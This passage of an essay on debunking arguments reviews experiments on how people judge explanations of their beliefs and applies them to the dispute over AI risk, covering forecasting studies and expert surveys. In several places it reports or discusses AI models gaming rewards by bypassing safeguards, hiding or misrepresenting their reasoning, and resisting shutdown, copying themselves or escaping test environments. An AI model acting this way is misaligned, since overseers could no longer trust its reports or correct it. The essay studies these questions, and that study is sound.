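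The average answer was 1.36 when the textbook said that activity in the region usually accompanies true beliefs, and −0.40 when it said that the activity usually accompanies false ones. So people accept the basic idea of a debunking argument, that an unreliable source is a reason for doubt. Participants made an exception for moral beliefs, as Dworkin would have done. They did not think, for example, that Michael should become less confident that killing an innocent person is wrong, even if the activity usually accompanied false beliefs.

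A third group learned only that the region was associated with beliefs on that subject, such as religious beliefs. This is no evidence about whether Michael's belief is true, but the average answer was 0.83. Plunkett and colleagues suspected that participants had inferred that his brain was working normally. In a second experiment, they told 107 participants that activity in the region had no connection with the truth of the belief. Participants still thought Michael should become more confident if the region was working normally, with an average of 0.75. If it was working abnormally, the average was close to zero.

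The third experiment extended this to explanations from genetics, cognitive psychology and childhood development. The fourth separated two meanings of "normal". Its 196 participants read that a pattern of brain activity linked to belief in God was either common or rare, and that it came from a brain system that was either doing what it had evolved to do or defective. Whether the pattern was common made no difference. Participants thought Michael should become more confident in God if the system was working as it had evolved to (an average of 0.39) and less confident if it was defective (−0.45). More than half of the people who signed up failed to qualify, mostly because they wrongly answered questions about what they had read, but including everyone did not change the results.

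This is almost the reverse of Street's argument, because the participants seem to have assumed that a system doing what it evolved to do will tend to produce true beliefs. That assumption is reasonable for eyesight, but whether it holds for beliefs about God or morality is the question in dispute.

Atheists also judged explanations differently depending on whose beliefs they explained. In the fifth experiment, 539 participants read that scientists had discovered what makes people more likely to believe in God, or more likely to be atheists. Some explanations involved normal brain activity and others involved abnormalities such as "mini-seizures". Participants then answered questions such as whether they would accept the finding, whether schools should teach it, and whether independent researchers should repeat it first. An abnormality made atheists more sceptical of an explanation of atheism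 but less sceptical of an explanation of belief in God. Believers showed no reliable difference of this kind, although they were more sceptical than atheists of all the explanations.

An atheist who demands better evidence that mini-seizures cause atheism may simply find the claim implausible, as the parent in the child-care example might. But the pattern means people are most likely to question a debunking explanation when it threatens them, which is also when they most need to take it seriously.

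All five experiments used short stories about hypothetical discoveries and mostly asked what someone else should believe. They may therefore reveal little about how people react to real news about their own upbringing. If people treat schooling as they treat brains, they will worry about a school that malfunctioned but not about one that worked as intended. They would then worry about Elga's Same Standards but not about Different Standards, where both schools work as intended and their students still reach opposite conclusions.

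## How the problem applies to believers and doubters about AI risk

People who think AI risk is large and people who think it is small often attribute each other's opinions to outside influences. They mostly mention influences that reach people as adults, such as movements, employers, professions and political loyalties. The people accused are therefore more like Cohen at Oxford than like the twins he imagined growing up in different religions. Both sides also give the merits reply.

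### The two cases

The case for serious risk starts from the fact that companies train AI by rewarding it for passing tests. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports for Axios that more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward, even by bypassing safeguards. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before acting. Mills's sources say that the most advanced unreleased models sometimes hide this reasoning or misrepresent it, and that researchers have no technical solution for controlling them. AI smarter than the people overseeing it could deceive them, and if it had the wrong goals, it might also resist being switched off. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, believes that any superintelligence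 derived from current methods will be uncontrollable and lead to human extinction.

The doubters' case starts from how new technologies spread. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously, and reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of social change depends more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. If this is right, people should have time to notice dangers and prepare for them, and making the models themselves safe is only one defence among several. Kapoor and colleagues also report that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected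 the papers that leading agents wrote.

### Stories about believers

The most ambitious account of what shaped believers' views is "The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Adherents of the first four look forward to technology transforming humanity. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do the most good they can, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, the paper traces much of the motivation for building artificial general intelligence (AGI) to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.

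In a 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traced the fear of extinction to movements that had placed their hopes in AGI. From the late 1980s, a small group of overlapping movements hoped for immortality, abundance and a civilisation spread across the stars, and AGI seemed the most direct way to get there. As AGI came to seem closer, some of their members began to fear that it would kill everyone and destroy this future. Longtermists then pioneered the field of AI safety to make sure that AGI would bring about the future they hoped for.

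Torres cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. If so, lowering the chance of extinction by one in 10⁴⁰ would save 10¹⁸ lives on average, which is over 100 million times the world's current population. Longtermism could therefore explain why people care about AI risk, but it does not explain why they think the risk is large, since with these numbers they would care even if the risk were tiny.

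Torres's story also covers people who think the risk is small. Torres counts both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen as TESCREALists, although Andreessen thinks catastrophe very unlikely. If the same ideas lie behind both opinions, they cannot by themselves explain why the two men disagree, but they may explain what the men agree on. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, is very critical of Torres but accepts that both men assume that human minds aren't special and that the future will soon become very strange. If these assumptions are wrong, arguing with each other will not help either man find out.

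Other stories concern recruitment. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe how the AI safety community develops and spreads its ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. People who already find the case for risk convincing are more likely to join such a community, so its members would mostly agree even if it never changed anyone's mind. They may also hear little from outside it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how the field built its own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths as a result. *Mind the Gap!* analyses a network of more than 6,000 papers and finds only fragile links between AI safety and AI ethics, which mostly studies harms that AI already causes.

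*Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats the TESCREAL claim and adds that AI safety researchers have overlapping sources of funding. The funding claim was truer a few years ago. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, the field once depended on a single donor, but government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Funders also do not seem to dictate which topics researchers choose. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as its grants of roughly $1 million would predict. But even researchers who choose freely among topics in AI safety still depend on somebody thinking that the field matters.

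Some people came to worry about AI without any of these movements. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960, decades before the Extropians, that as machines became more capable, the catastrophe of their dominance would come nearer. His example shows that the argument can persuade someone outside the movements, but not that today's believers would have found it persuasive without them.

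### Stories about doubters

The simplest explanation for doubt about AI risk is commercial interest. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the factions in the AI debate, attributes some positions to potential revenue and others to national security. Anyone with money in AI has reason to hope that the risk is small, because governments that feared it might restrict AI products. But critics of believers also point to a financial motive, since a warning that a product could end the world advertises its power.

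Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that the left has convinced itself, for a mix of good and bad reasons, that AI is something to hate, mock and ignore. Someone who distrusts AI companies may assume they exaggerate what their products can do, and so dismiss the danger too. The linguist Emily Bender makes the point about sales more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She traces the term "artificial intelligence" to a 1955 funding proposal, calls it a marketing term from the start, and says that people who speak of thinking machines rely on their audience's familiarity with science fiction. She may be right about the history, but a technology with a misleading name can still be dangerous.

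Professional habit may matter too. Kapoor and colleagues describe people who treat existing organisations, professions and rules as fixed, and who often work on protecting them from disruption. Such people are good at finding obstacles to change, so they may expect obstacles to stop AI even where it could get round them.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and admits to wanting this too. Butterick (2026), a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in eight lawsuits over generative AI, attributes the opposite view to fear. *Big AI to humanity* argues that scenarios in which rogue AI designs a supervirus are mainly an expression of fear. If fear can make people either deny a danger or dwell on it, knowing that someone is afraid does not show which way they are likely to be wrong.

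### How each side replies

Brennan defends believers on the merits, arguing that Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts rather than philosophy. On this account, people who think AI might cause extinction in 30 years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change, whatever their philosophy. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) answers the charge that believers are motivated by money, saying it would be odd for think tanks and non-profits to seek their fortune in such a niche and unintuitive subject. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2023, because safety startups have about $268 million of venture capital, by the count in *A genealogy of AI safety*, from investors who expect a return.

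Brennan is right that nobody has to accept longtermism to be afraid of dying in 30 years. But moving the dispute from values to facts helps only if the community did not also shape how its members judge facts. Brennan comes close to admitting that it might have, by saying that people who mostly talk to others who share their perspective easily miss its controversial assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues reply for the other side. They say they take the idea of AI improving itself seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts, and they want to test it. Most existing tests use tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and they think it does much worse on open-ended tasks. They also say that their worldview and priors about AI progress influence which questions they ask and how they try to answer them. This is more candid than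 the usual reply that an argument should be judged on its merits, but it doesn't show whether their priors are any good.

### What the influences might have done

The same influence can do several things at once, but the stories fit roughly into the three kinds that Nora's theatre-going illustrated.

| What the influence did | Believers | Doubters |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied arguments | Forums, career advisers and prizes introduced them to the case for risk | Their political circles introduced them mainly to reasons for scorning AI |
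| Distorted their assessment | Their jobs and friendships depend on taking the risk seriously | They have money in AI, or would find the risk too frightening to accept |
| Set their standards | Their community taught them to act on abstract arguments about unprecedented events | Their profession taught them to go by how earlier technologies turned out |

A person who has heard only one side's arguments can read the other side's only if somebody has written them down. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* noted in January 2025 that hardly any scholarly work rigorously developed the case against, and so took its arguments from the popular media. A student who read only academic papers would have had a lopsided list of arguments, even if she judged each one well. Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay three months later.

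Someone whose job or fears might be distorting their assessment can look for double standards. A believer impressed by an experiment in which a model deceived its testers can ask whether she would have trusted the same experiment if the model had been honest. A doubter who enjoys reading about AI's mistakes can ask whether he pays as much attention to its successes.

Reading the same papers and removing bias do not change the standards by which people judge arguments. Suppose someone argues that AI with almost any goal will resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. One person accepts this argument because they find no fault in it, while another wants to see AI systems repeatedly resist shutdown before giving it much weight. They could read all the same papers without bias and still disagree.

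### One believer and one doubter

Hannah joined an AI safety reading group at 19 and later took a career adviser's suggestion to work for a safety non-profit. Victor wrote his doctorate on how slowly factories adopted electricity, and now teaches the history of technology. Both think that an AI catastrophe would require five things:

- AI becomes far more capable than people in most fields.
- It pursues goals that its developers did not intend.
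- The developers fail to correct this in time.
- It gains control over people despite laws, rivals and other obstacles.
- People cannot win control back.

Hannah and Victor each estimate how likely every step is if the earlier ones have happened. Hannah thinks the arguments for all five steps are strong and gives each step 90%, so she puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.9⁵, or 59%. Victor thinks that an argument with no track record is little better than a guess, so he gives each step 50% and gets 3%. They have read the same papers, and both accept that with the other's education they would probably hold the other's opinion.

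Elga would ask whether their educations led them to break their own standards. Hannah thinks other people's agreement should count only if they reached it independently, but she realises that she settled on 90% partly because everyone at work had. If she would otherwise have said 80%, her total falls from 59% to 33%. Victor thinks people should be judged by their track records, but he has wrongly predicted several times that AI was about to stall, and he never counted those mistakes against himself. If he raises the first step to 90%, his total rises from 3% to 6%. They are now closer, but Elga's view doesn't require them to agree. If they had found no such lapses, he would have let them keep their original totals.

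Even if Hannah and Victor had found no lapses, Schechter would also ask that each be able to explain, at least to their own satisfaction, why their training would make them right about AI risk. Hannah can say that her community took powerful AI seriously long before most people did because it was willing to follow abstract arguments. This might explain why she would be right about the first step, but it gives little reason to trust her view on whether people could win back control. Victor can say that he has studied many technologies that took decades to change society. This would explain why he is good at judging obstacles to machines that people operate, but it may not extend to machines that act on their own. Both should therefore be somewhat less confident about the steps their explanations don't cover.

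On Schoenfield's earlier view, Hannah and Victor can both keep their opinions if both sets of standards are rational. Each can think their own standards are better at leading to the truth, but they would have to stop calling each other irrational. That would be a large concession in a dispute where one side calls the other a secular religion. Schoenfield's doubts about Cohen also apply to them, because both acquired the relevant standards as adults and these may conflict with what they believed before. Her later view would restrict them further. If both set their opinions aside and find that they have no exact estimate but are still sure that the risk is between 5% and 50%, Hannah could not return to 59% and Victor could not return to 3%.

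Vavova would ask whether Hannah and Victor have independent reason to think they are mistaken. They do if each considers the other equally able and well informed, and thinks both educations are equally good preparation for this question. Both should then lose confidence, and neither can argue that the other's education must be worse because it led to the wrong answer. Vavova would want them to revise their opinions even if they have followed their own standards perfectly. Elga would not, and Schoenfield's earlier view would not require it if both sets of standards are rational.

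Vavova's test is harder to apply to evidence that Hannah and Victor weigh differently. Victor might point out that people have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. This has nothing to do with the arguments about AI, so it looks like independent evidence against Hannah. She can answer that nobody would survive a correct prediction, so people would see only failed predictions even if some of the dangers had been serious. Victor thinks this answer is too clever, and Hannah thinks it is obviously right. They can agree to set aside their views about AI and still disagree about what the remaining evidence shows.

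### People who speak against their interest

Self-interest is a poor explanation for an opinion that goes against its holder's interests. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills, for the Axios article, that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others think the companies should stop training new models. Employees also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. AI company employees usually gain when their companies sell more AI, so a wish for money would more likely lead them to say the models are safe.

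Selection may still explain much of this. Two dozen is a small number for a reporter who is looking for worried people. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them and only 1% were this worried, there would still be 100 to find. Many employees may also have been worried before they arrived. Torres thinks longtermists were partly responsible for the founding of OpenAI and DeepMind, and members of the AI safety community have spread throughout the tech industry, according to a description of Ahmed's research by Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP.

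Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 300 of whom joined because they feared AI. If 280 of those 300 and 70 of the other 700 now say the company's models are too dangerous to release, four-fifths of the warnings come from people who already feared AI when they joined. Outsiders would learn more from the other 70 warnings, especially if only 14 of those 700 employees had agreed a year earlier. Self-selection can explain why a company has many worried employees, but not why people who joined for other reasons become worried later. Mills's sources describe such a change. They say that recent breakthroughs shocked researchers and that many employees no longer believe what they used to. Nobody has published figures showing how many of these employees had feared AI all along.

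The kind of claim the employees make also matters. If someone says that a model wrote a false account of its reasoning, they are describing something they saw, and other people could check it if the company released the records. If they say that nobody will be able to control the next model, they are also relying on their standards, which may have come from the same reading groups as Hannah's.

Some critics would deny that the warnings go against the companies' interests, because the warnings make the products sound powerful. This objection is more plausible for executives' public statements than for anonymous employees' accusations that those executives put profits first. The companies' replies were also more reassuring than the warnings. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when this was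 costly.

Doubters sometimes speak against their interest too. Narayanan and Kapoor are known for calling AI a normal technology, but they now say they expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. This concession makes it less likely that they are simply defending their reputation. But they have other interests, since they and Bommasani announced their position along with STABL, a new research organisation that exists to develop it. Torres, a former longtermist philosopher, is harder to classify. They gave up a view that their own circle held and reject the movements behind the fear of AI, but they still expect technology to cause a global catastrophe if development continues at its current rate, and Brennan notes that they support a moratorium on AI research.

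### Why the truth need not lie in between

When both sides have reason to doubt their standards, averaging their views does not settle the question, because different ways of averaging give different answers. If Hannah and Victor average their final answers, they get 31%. If they average their estimates for each step, they get 70% per step and 17% overall. The result also depends on who takes part. If a second person with Victor's opinion joined them, the average of the final answers would drop from 31% to 22%, even if the newcomer had simply taken Victor's course. And if one side's standards are sound and the other's are not, averaging makes the sound answer worse.

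Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan avoid this mistake. They draw a chart with one axis for how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and another for how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. In one corner they put people who expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles, including many AI company leaders and some of the industry's strongest critics. In the opposite corner are people who want to protect existing institutions from AI. Their own position is high on both axes, so it isn't a compromise between the two corners, though it may look like one. On medicine, for example, they accept that AI may speed up drug discovery and that trials will hold it back, so they ask how to make the trials faster.

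The chart is not neutral, however. Kapoor and colleagues say that people in the superintelligence corner often ignore the obstacles. Hannah would say she has considered the obstacles and thinks a sufficiently capable AI would overcome them. Whether she has taken them seriously enough depends on how strong they are, and she and Victor disagree about that.

They can make more progress by taking the steps separately, because evidence bears on some much more directly than on others. Evidence about AI's capabilities has come quickly. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years. Victor's 50% for the first step already looks too low. He can reply that a proof can be checked, and that AI might still do badly on open-ended work. Kapoor and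 colleagues plan to test this regularly by giving improved models long, messy tasks that include AI research. If Victor says in advance what result would change his mind, his training will have less chance to affect how he interprets the result.

Tests can also show whether models cheat or hide their reasoning, which is evidence about the second step. The companies' record of catching such behaviour is evidence about the third. If Hannah and Victor both became certain of the first two steps, her total would rise to 73% and his to 12.5%. That would take Victor closer to the old middle and Hannah further from it. Her total would then be about six times his, instead of 19 times.

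The last two steps are much harder to test. An experiment can show whether a model escapes from a test environment, but nobody can safely let AI take control of a society to find out whether people could win it back. Hannah and Victor have to estimate this from arguments and comparisons with other technologies, so the standards they learned through their educations matter most where there is least evidence to correct them.

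## What happened when the two sides of the AI risk dispute tested each other

Hannah and Victor are invented, but people much like them have spent weeks trying to change each other's minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes one such attempt, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would move one side towards the other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues organised it at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events.

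### Eight weeks of argument

The 22 participants worked through April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, and nine of those were superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars, usually no more than two years ahead. The other eleven were worried about AI and included AI safety researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended or approved these eleven.

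The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that left the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. Participants argued on an online forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks. On these calls, each had to summarise the other's view, which is close to considering the opposite.

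| Median answer | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 25% | 0.10% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, after | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes extinction, a halved population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
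| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The two sides' estimates of the risk of catastrophe moved slightly closer, but the arguments had little to do with it. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned a question the groups had debated, how often other species died out after humans arrived.

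The groups agreed much more about powerful AI and about the next thousand years than about this century. Several sceptics considered their own estimates of the risk alarmingly high. The dispute is therefore partly about how soon and how completely things could go wrong.

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against a suggestion by critics of an earlier tournament that sceptics hadn't absorbed the case for risk. At the end of the study, members of each group listed the best arguments on the other side, and their lists mostly matched what the other side would have said. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a summary of the study, noted that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right.

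This omission matters because the two groups started from opposite assumptions about whether catastrophe or survival requires several things to happen. Suppose there are five such things, each with an 80% chance, so the chance of all five happening is about 33%. Someone who thinks catastrophe requires all five will put the chance of catastrophe at 33%, while someone who thinks survival requires all five will put it at 67%. A concerned participant, whom the researchers call Teshi, named these approaches "default-success" and "default-failure".

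### What might have changed their minds

The researchers and participants proposed about 250 "cruxes", near-term questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. Participants then made forecasts on the most promising ones, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. The best question for narrowing the two sides' disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

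Yael, a concerned participant, put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9%, and Blake, a sceptic, put it at 0.2%. Yael would go up to 30.5% if testers found these abilities and down to 19.4% if they did not, while Blake would stay at about 0.2% either way. A positive finding would push them further apart. They expected the gap between them to narrow on average, by about one percentage point, or 5%, only because both thought a negative finding more likely.

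Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any single near-term question could explain about 5–10% of the disagreement. They think much of the rest comes from differences in outlook that go beyond AI, but they give no figure. Not all of the rest should be attributed to outlook, because participants did not say how they would respond to several surprises at once, and better questions may exist. The sceptics' low starting estimates also limit how far they could expect to move. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because that possibility alone would raise the present estimate above 0.1%.

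Some of the answers were also unstable. The researchers asked participants how high they would put the risk if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median answer among the concerned participants was 37%. When the researchers asked for about an hour's work on the same question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's original estimate of 25%.

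For both groups, the most informative question due to be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics wanted to know whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk at 5% or more. The concerned group wanted to know whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates. The median sceptic's estimate would not change if those researchers halved theirs.

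Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants meant simply to follow their peers. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. But each group uses its own standards to decide whose reasoning to trust, like the reader of Lewis's consumer magazines.

### Different standards or something else

This is roughly what we would expect if the groups had different standards. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics relied more on how slowly the world usually changes. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, when humans had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that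 humans would survive alongside something smarter than they are.

The same argument can push the groups further apart because their priors differ. If a sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned participant who puts it at 25% both accept that an argument doubles the odds, they should move to 0.2% and 40%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They analysed the earlier tournament, in which four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, also did little to change either side's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result could soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future.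 These believers also overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

In Elga's terms, this explanation implies that people are breaking their own standards. The extreme long-range forecasts fit either explanation, because someone who trusts theoretical arguments will rely on them most where there is least data. The mistake about other people's opinions is harder to excuse, because it is an error by anyone's standards.

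The result may also partly reflect selection, since the researchers recruited people because they disagreed. The sceptics had all taken part in the tournament and still put the risk of extinction below 1%, so the group probably excluded anyone whom arguments could easily persuade to worry. Eight weeks of discussion also produced little new evidence about AI, so even open-minded people might not have changed their minds much.

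Readers of the Institute's summary offered two further explanations. One argued that anybody who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory, because the historical record favors the other side. If so, the concerned group may not favor long arguments in general. Another reader thought that the concerned group had more to lose by changing their minds, since if they are right they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. That may be true, although superforecasters could also lose their reputation for not being carried away by dramatic stories.

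A third reader suggested distinguishing between some of these explanations by checking whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on other subjects. If they do, they have a standard that the sceptics lack, but if they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold. Rosenberg and colleagues say they would like to study this. Their experiment shows that intelligent people can understand each other's arguments and still disagree by a factor of more than 100, but it cannot show which group has the better standards.

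### Whether knowledge brings concern

Many AI experts have never studied the arguments as closely as these participants did. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics who had published on machine learning. Their answers divided them into two clusters, those who saw AI as a tool that its users can control and those who saw future AI as an agent that may escape control.

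Experts who knew more about AI safety tended to be more worried. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI with almost any goal will seek certain other things, such as its own survival. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to say that warnings of catastrophe are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers). The contrast was sharper for "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among those who knew this topic well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

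Field suggests that doubt may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. If so, experts who read the safety literature come to understand the risk better. But the same figures could arise if people who are already worried are more likely to read it. Suppose 20 of 100 experts are already worried. If 15 of those 20 study AI safety, and so do 16 of the other 80, then 48% of the people who know the subject will be worried and only 7% of those who don't, even though the reading has changed nobody's mind.

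The most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning itself, so doubters could reverse Field's explanation and say that fear comes from not knowing how the systems work. Selection could also explain this gap in knowledge, since people who join the field because of its arguments about the future may have less reason to study statistical methods.

Field's survey included a small experiment that bears on the choice between the enlightenment and selection explanations. Each respondent read one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. The texts were assigned at random, so prior concern could not explain any difference between the groups. Respondents became slightly more worried on average, but the changes were too small to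 distinguish from chance. This counts against the idea that a brief introduction is enough to change experts' minds, but it provides little evidence about the effect of years of study.

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration provide a better test of the effect of longer study. They read material that Open Philanthropy's staff had chosen, questioned AI risk experts and typically worked for 80 hours, yet their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. So people can know the arguments well and remain unconvinced. But the sceptics had already heard the arguments without being persuaded, so experts who have never heard them might react differently.

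The sample limits what the survey can show about experts in general. About 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those with strong views about AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. They made up only about 9% of respondents, but they were much better informed about safety and much more worried than the rest, so they may account for much of the correlation.

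Researchers can also look for where the arguments diverge. *Why They Disagree*, a study of AI debates on the Lex Fridman Podcast, sorts the differences into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. This could show Hannah and Victor which premise to discuss, but each would still have to decide whether it was plausible.

### Scoring the forecasts

Predictions offer a check that depends less on anyone's standards. Whether AI wins a gold medal in mathematics does not depend on what Hannah or Victor considers a good argument. In the 2022 tournament that preceded the adversarial collaboration, 169 specialists and superforecasters answered questions about threats including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

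The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviews the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four of them concerned what AI would be able to do. The table shows how likely each group had thought the results that actually occurred, according to the Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

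| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Each of the four results alone favours the specialists' view of AI progress by between two and four to one. Together they would favour it by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to a single result measured four times.

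The specialists were also more worried about extinction, but this result is weak support for their worry because the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. On climate technology, the superforecasters came closer. The median specialist expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the median superforecaster expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would make their forecasts more accurate only when the field does move quickly.

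The Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the long-term risk of various catastrophes. This is weak evidence that worried and unworried people are equally good forecasters, because the questions were not a very demanding test of skill. Individual participants did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended existing trends.

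By the end of 2026, AI had gone far beyond these results. The adversarial collaboration had asked whether, by 2030, AI would supply the key ideas for solving at least one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 10%. The Riemann hypothesis was one of those problems, and the proof that Mills described came more than three years before the deadline. These were ten-minute forecasts by small groups, but they show that worried people don't always expect faster progress.

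Participants had also said how the result would change their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. The median concerned participant's estimate would be 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it did not. The median sceptic's would be 0.12% if AI solved it and 0.10% if it did not. By their own account, then, one of AI's most impressive achievements should barely affect the dispute. But they may have misjudged how they would react. Many concerned participants had expected particular policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates during the project because politicians were paying more attention to AI.

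### From benchmarks to catastrophe

Good forecasts about AI's abilities are relevant mainly to the first of Hannah and Victor's five steps. Rosenberg and colleagues ask whether the side that turns out to be right about 2030 should be trusted about 2100, but leave the question open.

Waiting until 2100 would not settle the dispute either. The sceptics gave a 99.88% probability to reaching that year without a catastrophe, and the concerned group gave 80%. That outcome would favour the sceptics by only about five to four, so people who had good reason to side with the concerned group beforehand could reasonably continue to do so. A catastrophe would favour the concerned group by more than 160 to one, but few people, if any, would be left to learn from it.

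People therefore have to rely on questions that can be settled sooner, and judge how closely these resemble the one they care about. If Hannah predicted AI's abilities better than Victor over the next four years, she could say that the same reasoning leads her to expect a loss of control. Victor could answer that she still had no record of predicting how societies respond to machines. Which reply seems stronger depends on how much one trusts abstract arguments or historical comparisons, and Hannah and Victor already disagreed about that.

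They could narrow the gap by forecasting events closer to the later steps, such as how quickly developers notice and correct a model that resists shutdown, or whether governments act on a warning from testers. If Victor kept forecasting these events better, Hannah would have a reason to move towards his position that did not depend on accepting his view of history. She would still have to decide whether the way people handle a model they can switch off is a good guide to how they would handle one they can't.
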